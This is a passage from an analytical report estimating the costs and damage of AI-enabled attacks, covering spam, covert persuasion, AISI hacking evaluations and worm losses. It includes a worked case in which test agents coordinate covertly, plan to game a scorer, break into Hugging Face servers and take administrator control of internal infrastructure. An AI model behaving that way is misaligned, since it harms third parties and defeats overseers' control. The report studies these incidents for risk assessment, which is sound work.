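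A joining fee makes spam more expensive but can also deter real people. Another small server charges $50 a year, which would raise the cost of spam in the worked example to about $5 per post, over 300 times as much. But suppose 1,000 real people apply each year and the fee deters 5 percent of them, so the community loses 50 newcomers. Valuing each membership at the $50 fee puts the loss at $2,500. This is a minimum, because membership can be worth far more than the fee to someone who is isolated.

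An attack can damage trust even after it ends. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses a discontinued field experiment in which accounts run by language models covertly joined debates on an online forum. After the experiment had finished, users and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of members without consent. People had already argued in good faith with invented characters, and deleting the posts could not change that.

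Anyone estimating the damage can measure some of these effects without putting a dollar value on them, for example by comparing the numbers of rejected applicants, departing members and weekly posts before and after an attack. These counts should appear beside the damage figure, because leaving them out treats the harm as zero.

### Covert persuasion

Influence campaigns try to change opinions, and the best recent measurement suggests that this is hard to do covertly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then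 had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the covert version and 21 points in the open conversation. The 1-point effect was within the margin of error.

The main obstacle was getting participants to encounter the subject of basic income. They were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of those using the covert version had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to the platform, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. Over the eight weeks, the subject came up in an average of only two or three conversations per person.

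Compute was again a minor cost. If an open conversation takes 20,000 tokens, it costs 4 cents at $2 per million. With a 21-point effect, about five conversations change one answer, for 20 cents of compute. People willing to sit through the conversation are scarcer than compute, and the experiment had to pay them. The effect may also fade. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues on attitudes to social media, the effect of a conversation fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks.

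A swarm on a public forum could be more persuasive than a single chatbot because it can start discussions and its accounts can pose as many independent people who agree. The experiment tested neither of these, so the covert result is not an upper limit for swarms. But raising a subject more often also makes a campaign easier to notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the public quickly noticed.

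## Intrusion: what a break-in costs and what harm it does

A swarm that breaks into computer systems needs few accounts and no audience, so compute can make up most of its cost. The harm from break-ins varies far more than the harm from spam. Many cost their victims little, but in 2017 one malicious program caused about $10 billion in losses.

### Cost per successful break-in

As with spam, the failures add to the cost of each success:

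cost per break-in = average cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If an attempt costs $200 on average and one in four succeeds, each break-in costs $800.

The best current figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, simulates the well-secured network of a research company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. The table combines figures from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

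| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, at an average of $2.30 per million. Peter Steinberger's coding agents cost close to that in Fast Mode, at $2.16 per million tokens, so a per-token price based on coding seems to apply to hacking too.

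If every attempt succeeds, the cost per break-in equals the cost per attempt, $168. But a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, and each of its break-ins would cost $215 on average. The formula also uses the mean cost per attempt, which is higher than the median if a few runs take much longer than the rest. Neither correction is likely to change the order of magnitude.

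The test conditions matter more. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alerts, and AISI had turned off some security features that did not work well in the simulation. The models only had to gain administrative control of the research systems, whereas a thief would still have to find something valuable and get it out. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

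Against a real company with equally good security, each of these differences would raise the cost of an attempt or lower the success rate. So $168 is a lower bound for such a company, but not for every break-in, because many organisations have much weaker security. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. AISI also notes that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve its results.

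### How quickly the cost has fallen

In April 2026, no model had come close to this. AISI's main test at the time, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

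AISI capped each attempt in April at 100 million tokens. If Mythos Preview had cost $2.30 per million tokens, an attempt that reached the cap would have cost $230. Each successful break-in would then have cost up to $767 at a success rate of three in ten, or up to $383 at six in ten. Mythos may well have cost more per token, which would raise both figures. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into a much better-defended network for $168.

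Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones and by four months on narrower hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If the seven-month gap holds, an open-weight model could solve Zero Energy by about mid-2027. This forecast is weak because the gap is based on few tests, and AISI cautioned in an earlier comparison that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability.

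The gap matters for cost because OpenAI can refuse requests, monitor its customers and close their accounts. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented or hijacked machines avoids all three.

### What $1 million would buy

Neither money nor time would stop a large swarm from making thousands of break-in attempts. At $168 per attempt, $1 million pays for 5,952 attempts, which would take about 92,000 agent-hours. A swarm of 1,000 agents could supply those hours in under four days. At $28,600 a day, the key stolen from METR could have paid for 170 attempts daily.

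Far fewer would succeed, partly because all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes were against the same network. They show that the model can reliably repeat an attack, but not that it can succeed against other networks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two successful models, on 226 challenges built from real systems of varying difficulty. The model solved 86 (38 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

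Earlier attempts would also make later ones less likely to succeed. Once one victim discovers how the attackers got in, others can close the same gap, and the company supplying the model can shut down the swarm's accounts. The swarm would also run out of attractive targets, because few of the organisations it could break into would have anything it wanted.

Suppose that 10 percent of attempts gain a first foothold, 40 percent of those could go on to take over the network, and defenders stop half of the takeovers in time. Then 2 percent of attempts succeed. Each successful break-in costs $8,400, which is 50 times the test figure, so the $1 million pays for 119 of them.

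That assumes every failure costs as much as a success. An agent that can't get a foothold might give up after spending $20. The average attempt would then cost $34.80 and each break-in $1,740, so $1 million would buy about 575 break-ins. An attacker who recognises hopeless targets early can get nearly five times as many break-ins for the same money. These percentages are all assumptions, and the chance of a first foothold is probably the hardest to estimate because AISI's tests begin after that point.

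Evidence from real attacks is only starting to appear. In September 2026, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC said that AI was reducing attackers' costs, and it partly blamed cheap open models and the illegal resale of access to paid ones. It also said that none of the weaknesses exploited were new. The attackers seem to be choosing easy targets, for which the cost per break-in could be well below $8,400.

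### Why the typical loss and the average loss differ

Most break-ins cause modest losses and a few cause enormous ones, so the median loss can be a small fraction of the mean, as with the published thefts of AI access. These invented figures for 1,000 break-ins show how wide the gap can be:

| Number of break-ins | Loss from each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | $20,000 | $18 million |
| 90 | $500,000 | $45 million |
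| 9 | $10 million | $90 million |
| 1 | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The median loss is $20,000, but the mean is $1.15 million, almost 58 times as much. One break-in accounts for 87 percent of total losses. A random sample of 100 cases would have a 90 percent chance of missing that break-in, and would then average about $150,000. A sample of ordinary cases can therefore give a good estimate of the median but a very poor one of the mean.

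Real losses vary at least as widely. GovAI's report on computer worms, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, cites an official US review of large cyberattacks. The two costliest were the theft of personnel records from the US government, at $760 million, and a breach at the health insurer Anthem, at $376 million. Eight companies hit by the NotPetya worm in 2017 lost a total of $1.8 billion, an average of $225 million each. The insurer Lloyd's modelled a worm that infects 250,000 companies and estimated direct losses of $59 billion, or $236,000 per company. The NotPetya average is nearly 1,000 times as high, partly because it covers only companies with losses large enough to report.

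A small company deciding whether it could survive a break-in needs something like the median, adjusted for its size, while an insurer or a government needs the mean because it bears the combined cost of many break-ins.

The same choice changes the leverage of the $1 million attack. In the invented distribution, 119 break-ins would cause $137 million of damage on average, a leverage of 137. But there is an 89 percent chance that none of them would be the billion-dollar case, and the expected damage would then be only $18 million, a leverage of 18. A run of such attacks could therefore look quite harmless until one of them included the billion-dollar case.

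### WannaCry and NotPetya

The largest losses on record probably came from two worms released in 2017. WannaCry, apparently released to raise money for North Korea, encrypted files on about 230,000 machines. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, infected roughly 670,000. GovAI estimates that WannaCry did about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

The NotPetya figure comes mainly from one academic study, by Crosignani and colleagues. They added up the losses reported by the eight companies, then compared the companies' customers with similar firms that had no connection to the attack. The customers' revenue was $7.3 billion lower than expected, four times the direct loss. The two losses total $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

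This total could be too high or too low. Competitors may have picked up some of the lost sales, which would make the loss to society smaller than the loss to the victims. But the study left out Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections occurred. GovAI also made another estimate from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP, adjusting for incomes elsewhere. That gave $2.6 billion, but GovAI trusts it less because nobody can verify the claim.

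The cost of WannaCry is even harder to estimate. A study of English hospitals put their losses at about £6 million, while the UK health department estimated £92 million for the National Health Service. If the health service's share of the damage matched its share of the world economy, these figures would imply global losses of $4.4 billion and $68 billion. Using its own assumptions, GovAI gets about $1 billion from the lower figure. It suggests an upper limit of $4 billion, which assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000.

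Both worms could have done far more harm. A researcher found an off switch in WannaCry about seven hours after the attack began, while infections were doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. NotPetya's makers had designed it to stay mostly within Ukraine. One to two months before the attacks, software makers had also released fixes for the flaw both worms used, so many machines were already safe.

GovAI made several rough estimates of the worst case:

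| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for six more hours | $66 billion |
| WannaCry spreads for 13 more hours and no machine has the fix | $3.9 trillion |
| Every country loses the share of GDP that Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion |
| The worm destroys 5 percent of the world's computers, at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Lloyd's three scenarios for a similar worm | $85 billion to $193 billion |

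The trillion-dollar figure is not credible, because defenders would disconnect machines as a worm spread and damage doesn't rise in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less. GovAI estimates about $100 billion in damage from worse versions of the two 2017 worms. Security has improved since then, so for a worm released today it uses a range of $10 billion to about $150 billion.

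### How reliable are damage figures?

Earlier damage estimates are much less reliable than these. The best-known collection, compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, lists losses of $65 billion for the 2003 worm SoBig and $67 billion for the 2004 worm MyDoom. If these figures were right, each worm would have cost over six times as much as NotPetya. GovAI considers them substantial overestimates, and Johansmeyer also warns that they have no traceable method.

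Estimates of the damage from the same event can differ widely. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, figures for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One source puts the damage from the Melissa worm at over $1 billion, but the figure in its creator's plea agreement is more than $80 million. Many of the numbers come from consultancies, which may have gained business by publishing alarming figures. Johansmeyer chose the highest estimate for each event to show that, even then, cyberattacks cost less than many people argue. That is sound for his purpose, but anyone who uses his figures as best guesses will overstate the damage.

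Dollar figures also omit some harms. The stolen personnel records included security-clearance data on millions of Americans, and the $760 million figure does not measure what a foreign intelligence service could do with them. Losses in poor countries look small in dollars, but a lost dollar matters more to someone with a low income.

An estimator can limit these errors by accepting only figures with a published method and using the same definition of damage throughout. D measures gross losses, so the estimator should not subtract a competitor's extra sales from it, although a study of harm to the whole economy would.

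### How much more damage could AI cause?

The GovAI survey mentioned earlier is one of the few attempts to estimate the expected loss from a hacking ability. GovAI asked cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, about "elite exploits". This is its term for programs that can remotely take control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms both relied on elite exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency, and GovAI believes that making such exploits is the main obstacle to another worm of this kind.

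Respondents compared a world without further progress in AI with a hypothetical one. In the hypothetical world, a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI models let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. GovAI asked respondents to assume that these models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

To calculate the risk, GovAI sorts possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the probability that they could release such a worm by the probability that they would. It then combines the classes:

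expected damage = (1 − chance that no class attacks) × damage per attack

For example, suppose there are only two classes, with a 5 percent and a 10 percent chance of attacking in a given year. The chance that neither attacks is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent, so the chance of an attack is 14.5 percent. If the attack would cause $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1.45 billion a year. If AI raises the first class's chance to 40 percent, the chance of an attack rises to 46 percent and the expected damage rises to $4.6 billion a year, an increase of about $3.2 billion.

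With GovAI's real inputs, AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in harm a year. This estimate counts only the first major attack in a year and assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. When respondents estimated the risk directly, without the formula, it rose about three- to fivefold.

The survey was small, with 21 respondents in the first wave and 17 in the second, only four of them experts. GovAI chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. GovAI supplied the formula's figure for damage per attack instead of asking respondents to estimate it. It also considered only worms that can't rewrite themselves after release, unlike the laboratory worm that adapted its attack to each machine. The result is best read as no more precise than "billions of dollars a year".

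Its median expert expected the hypothetical to come true in 2031, and its median superforecaster in 2029. GovAI now says that both dates "appear conservative", because models became much better at developing exploits in 2026. It does not think the hypothetical has come true yet, since nobody has publicly released a model as capable as Mythos without strong safeguards. Zero Energy doesn't settle the question, because although the models did original security research there, AISI did not measure how much they would help a moderately skilled person.

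### Leverage, and defenders with the same models

A worm's leverage can be thousands of times that of spam because one exploit works on every machine with the same flaw. GovAI believes that WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least one person-year of work by people with state-level skill. If that work cost $500,000, leverage was about 2,000 for WannaCry and 20,000 for NotPetya. But the attackers got their exploits free from the leak. A swarm that had to spend $10 million finding an equivalent would still have a leverage of nearly 1,000 if it caused as much damage as NotPetya.

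Most attackers have little reason to cause that much damage. A thief gains nothing from the losses of a victim's customers, and a worm attracts more attention from police and governments than a quiet theft. But attackers can cause large losses without intending to. GovAI notes that much of NotPetya's damage may have been accidental, including the harm it did to companies in Russia. An estimate based only on a swarm's goals could therefore miss most of the possible damage.

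Defenders can use the same models to raise an attacker's costs. If all 5,952 targets of the $1 million attack tested their own networks first, at $168 each, the tests would also cost $1 million in total. Repairs would cost about $6 million if each organisation needed 20 hours of work at $50 an hour. If those repairs cut the share of successful attempts from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the attacker's cost per break-in would rise from $8,400 to $33,600, which is more than the $20,000 median loss in the invented distribution. The mean loss would still be 34 times the attacker's cost, so the threat may remain too harmful to ignore even if a typical break-in costs the attacker more than the victim loses.

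There are signs that defenders are doing this. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that a failed attack wastes only some tokens, while a faulty repair can shut down a company's own systems.

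Timing also favours attackers at first. AI can help write both exploits and fixes, but it does less to speed up installing the fixes, which depends on each organisation's decisions. GovAI expects this delay to help attackers for up to about three months after a new ability appears. Defenders should start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as software that AI has already checked replaces older versions. Giving trusted defenders a four-month head start on a new model would shorten the dangerous period, though several survey respondents doubted that four months would be enough.

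## A worked case: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of AI agents acting together offensively without authorisation. Two reports published on 26 August 2026 describe it in detail. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is by Wijk and colleagues, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Neither report gives a price for the swarm's compute or a total for the damage, so both figures have to be estimated.

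### What happened

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 of them shared a message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 90 percent of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

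The agents were trying to pass the test, and part of it was probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task without solving it. But they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained this way, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

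The main phase of the attack began early on 11 July and involved about 700 agents. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run their own code on 41 production workers (the servers that process datasets), read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July.

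The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues linked 99 of 100 randomly sampled messages to agents in their records. The figure of 700 is less reliable because it comes from an AI model's reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts, and the researchers warn that they did not always catch the model's errors.

### What the swarm's compute was worth

OpenAI removed the agents' token budgets from the published version of the outside report, so the estimate has to use the number of agents, the days they ran and the daily cost of Peter Steinberger's coding agents. At his rates of $100 per agent-day at standard speed and $435 in Fast Mode, 1,200 agents running for one to five days used between $120,000 and $2.6 million of compute at list price.

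| Who is counted, and for how long | Standard speed | Fast Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 agents on the board, one day | $120,000 | $522,000 |
| 1,200 agents on the board, two days | $240,000 | $1.04 million |
| 1,200 agents on the board, five days | $600,000 | $2.6 million |
| 700 attackers only, one day | $70,000 | $305,000 |
| 20,000 agents in the whole test, one day | $2 million | $8.7 million |

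The agents almost certainly ran for less than five days on average. New batches arrived on 10 and 11 July, and a large share of all the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. An agent that ran from the main board's first message, late on 8 July, until then would have lasted just over three days. Two days is a more plausible average, which narrows the range to $240,000 to $1.04 million.

The cost per agent-day is harder to check. The research model was never for sale, so it has no list price. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the price of a leading model is a reasonable substitute. OpenAI also gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. The estimate is too low if those agents used more tokens per hour than Steinberger's, but not if they only ran for longer, because the number of agent-days already includes the extra time. Some agents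 also spent time waiting for replies or for a system to recover, which would have lowered their cost per day.

The cost estimate depends most on which agents count as part of the swarm. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, and running even 20,000 would have cost at least $2 million a day. But most never used the board, so their compute should be counted as part of the test, not the swarm. The 700 attackers are a better basis for an attack budget. Most of their activity against Hugging Face fell within about 20 hours, between the morning of 11 July and the mass stoppage that night, so one day of compute per attacker is a fair allowance.

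A second estimate can be made from the hardware needed. If each B300 chip runs one to five agents, as estimated earlier for a leading model, 1,200 agents would need 240 to 1,200 chips. Over one to five days, that is 5,760 to 144,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $62,000 to $1.6 million at the November rental price. This range overlaps with most of the first, but both methods assume the same number of days, so the overlap doesn't confirm that number.

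All of this compute was inherited, so OpenAI bore the loss. If OpenAI reran the affected tests on extra capacity, the displacement share would be about 0.3. The true share may be lower, because agents given impossible tasks would have produced little of value even if they had followed the rules.

### What the attack cost

The largest cost with a published figure is OpenAI's investigation, which had used 3 million GPU-hours by 5 August, equivalent to about 7,800 chips running around the clock from 20 July to that date. The infrastructure experts valued this compute at between about $4 million, if OpenAI used its older chips, and $15 million, if it used newer ones. Forlini calls $7 million "a safe bet". OpenAI was still investigating in mid-August, so the final figure is probably higher.

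Only part of that total relates to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents scanned over 7 billion log entries, and OpenAI's report also covers message boards that agents had been using since May, a separate breach of OpenAI's own systems, and cheating in past training runs. Nobody has published how the GPU-hours were divided. If a quarter of them went to the Hugging Face attack, the cost would be $1 million to $3.75 million.

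If the chips came out of OpenAI's existing research budget, the investigation's cost is hard to separate from the cost of delayed research. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI infrastructure and security engineer, told the security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Some of that slowdown and the 3 million GPU-hours may be the same cost.

By 23 July, OpenAI had also reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. The halted work could be the largest loss, since training a leading model is expensive, but OpenAI has given no figure.

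It is also debatable whether the halted research counts as damage from the attack. The attack revealed that the model had learned to cheat and to break into systems during training, which OpenAI would have had to deal with sooner or later. As with military spending after September 2001, much of the loss came from decisions made afterwards. The halted research is best listed separately, with no dollar value, so that readers can decide whether to include it.

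The outside review was much cheaper. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of free API credits, which would have cost OpenAI around $120,000 to supply at a 70 percent margin. The credits come to about $308 per transcript at list price, within the range of what it cost to run one agent for a day. Having AI read everything a swarm did can therefore cost about as much as running the swarm. The researchers took no payment from OpenAI, so their own organisations paid for their time.

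### Hugging Face's own losses

Hugging Face has described its response but not what it cost, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Staff worked around the clock, and the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. If 20 employees each spent four 40-hour weeks on the response at $100 an hour, their time would cost $320,000. Another 400 hours from outside specialists at $500 an hour would bring the total to $520,000. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

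Compute was probably a minor part of the cost. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Renting eight B300 chips for a full day would cost about $2,100. Hugging Face needed to know what the intruders had done on its systems. OpenAI's bill was so much larger because it also wanted to know why its models had behaved that way and where else they had done so.

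Users bore some of the cost too. Hugging Face advised them to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. If 100,000 people spent ten minutes on this and their time was worth $50 an hour, the cost to users would be about $833,000, more than the assumed cost of the company's own response. Nobody has reported how many people followed the advice.

*Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million of compute. OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July. Delangue wanted the compute so that Hugging Face's community could build defences against future attacks, and did not present the sum as a measure of the company's losses. He was not suing OpenAI (*Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, TechSpot, 2026). Including the $100 million in D would make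 the damage look at least several times larger without any evidence that anyone had lost that amount.

On 29 September, a public interest law group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. The group is asking for a court order against further unauthorised access, which would not put a price on the harm. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the case has no merit. An insurance payout or a regulator's fine might provide an independent figure for the harm, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has described one in its account of the attack.

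### Comparing the investigation with the compute

On these estimates, the value of OpenAI's investigation was between about 1.5 times ($4 million ÷ $2.6 million) and 125 times ($15 million ÷ $120,000) the value of the swarm's compute. With Forlini's $7 million and an average run of two days, the ratio is between 7 and 29.

These ratios use the list price for the swarm's compute, but the experts valued the investigation at roughly what OpenAI pays for compute. At OpenAI's cost, the swarm's compute is worth $36,000 to $780,000, and the ratio rises to between 5 and about 420. Comparing GPU-hours avoids the need for prices. The investigation used 3 million GPU-hours and the swarm used an estimated 5,760 to 144,000, so the ratio is between 21 and 520.

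Finding out what a swarm did can therefore cost far more than running it. But these figures don't show how much damage an attacker could cause per dollar, because OpenAI chose how much to spend and had unusual reasons to spend a lot. It was preparing to go public, and the legal position was unclear. It also had the agents' complete reasoning, which the victim of an anonymous attacker would not have. If a criminal had sent the same swarm against Hugging Face, no one would have used 3 million GPU-hours to study OpenAI's training runs.

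Leverage against Hugging Face alone is probably much lower. With an assumed response cost of $520,000 and an attack budget of $70,000 to $305,000, it is about 2 to 7. Adding the users' time raises it to between 4 and 19. Both ranges depend on guesses about staffing and users, and exclude any value for the stolen code and data.

The total damage probably exceeded the value of the swarm's compute, unless most of the investigation had little to do with this attack. If the compute was worth $2.6 million, the top of the range, and the displacement share was 0.3, its value would exceed the damage only if harm and clean-up totaled less than $1.8 million. Even at the experts' lowest valuation, that is only 46 percent of the investigation's cost, before counting anything that Hugging Face or its users lost. If the compute was worth $1.04 million, the limit falls to about $730,000, or 18 percent of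 the investigation's cost.

### Compute the agents could have taken

The swarm might have obtained much more compute than it used. On 19 July, after the Hugging Face attack had ended, agents in a separate test gained administrator control of a cluster (a group of machines managed as one system) in OpenAI's research environment. These agents ran on a different internal model, and OpenAI says their actions played no part in the attack.

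It is tempting to count the whole cluster as compute the swarm acquired, but that confuses three things:

- **Access** means that the agents can give the machines instructions.
- **Use** means that the machines do work for the agents, for some number of hours.
- **Lasting possession** means that the agents can keep using the machines after the owner tries to remove them.

G includes only compute that is actually used. Access makes that use possible, and possession determines how long it can continue. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 B300 chips, which rent for $10.85 an hour each. The chip count is invented, since OpenAI has not said how large its cluster was.

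| What the agents do with the cluster | Value of the compute |
|---|---|
| Gain control but run nothing | $0 |
| Use 5 percent of the chips for a day | $13,000 |
| Use all the chips for a day | $260,000 |
| Keep all the chips for a year | $95 million |

In every case, a news report could truthfully say that agents had taken control of 1,000 chips. Yet the value varies by a factor of about 7,300, even among the cases where the agents use the chips.

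In the real case, the agents controlled the cluster only briefly. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and early on 20 July its staff shut down six workloads that agents had created and removed 22 administrator accounts. They then began rebuilding the whole cluster. OpenAI does not describe the agents running copies of a model there. The cluster may not have been suitable for this, because a test environment can consist mostly of ordinary servers while the model runs on AI chips elsewhere.

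Agents had longer access to an internal service that supplied software to OpenAI's tests. They gained administrator control of it on 26 June and kept it for about nine days, until OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the test responsible, but they decided that it didn't need to stop. Control of the service helped the agents communicate and run commands, but it didn't give them nine days' use of a large stock of AI chips.

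The machines at Hugging Face were probably worth little as compute. If the 41 workers were ordinary servers that rent for $1 an hour each, renting all of them for two days would have cost about $2,000. The agents attacked to get the information those machines could reach, so the price of the hardware is a poor guide to how much harm they could do.

The swarm did not control the compute it ran on. Many agents stopped at once on 12 July, and the attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues don't know the cause, but think an outside process probably ended the runs. The agents also had separate budgets for their tasks. The agent that started the main board could pass its notes to another with a much larger budget, but the researchers do not describe any way for agents to pool their remaining compute.

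Public facts therefore aren't enough to estimate the dollar value of the compute the agents could have taken. A defensible estimate would need the number and type of chips they could reach, the share they could have used without disrupting other work, and the time before someone noticed. OpenAI could supply the number and type of chips and perhaps estimate the usable share. The time before detection would still be partly a guess, because agents trying to keep control of a cluster might behave differently from agents trying to pass a test.

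## Setting an attacker budget for one platform and comparing it with the damage

A swarm's total compute is a poor guide to the attack budget any one platform faces, because the swarm will rarely spend it all in one place. If a swarm with $1 million of compute spread it evenly over 10,000 small sites, each would face an attack budget of $100. If only one site held what the attackers were after, that site might face the whole $1 million. The attack budget therefore depends mainly on whether the attackers want money or have some other goal.

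### What a profit-seeker would spend

For attackers who want money, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula. An exploit here is a working way to take advantage of a flaw in software:

value = profit per exploit × number of people affected − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An attack makes money only if the total profit from users exceeds the upfront cost, so dividing that cost by the profit per user gives the minimum number of users that makes a program worth attacking. Carlini and colleagues say that an attacker with an upfront cost of $1,000 would need at least several thousand users to expect any profit. At an assumed profit of 25 cents per user, the break-even point is 4,000 users.

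Small sites and little-used programs have been fairly safe because they offer attackers less return on their spending. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Honest security researchers also tend to ignore such programs, so flaws in them remain unfixed.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI changes this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The search cost $270. The model identified 54 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 19, including three serious ones. At $90 per serious flaw, the break-even point would fall from 4,000 users to 360.

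However, the $270 leaves out the researchers' time. If checking each report took half an hour at $50 an hour, the checks would cost $1,350, bringing the cost of each serious flaw to $540. The attack would then need 2,160 users to break even, more than any of the extensions had. Carlini and colleagues also thought the attack was unlikely to be profitable at 2025 prices. Even companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for similar flaws.

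If prices fell 13-fold a year, the same search would have cost about $6 eighteen months later, or $2 per serious flaw. Models have also become better at testing their own findings, which reduces the need for human checks. At $2 per flaw, eight users would be enough. The cost of the search then hardly matters, and the attacker's main obstacles are turning access into money and avoiding arrest.

AI may also make each victim more profitable. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory prototype that ran an extortion attack without human help and tailored its demand to the victim, for about $0.70 a run. The paper reports that average ransom payments had passed $2 million by 2025, as gangs concentrated on prominent targets. At $0.70 a run, a victim who would pay only a few hundred dollars could be worth attacking. But the $0.70 excludes gaining access to the machine,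 negotiating and collecting payment, which probably cost far more.

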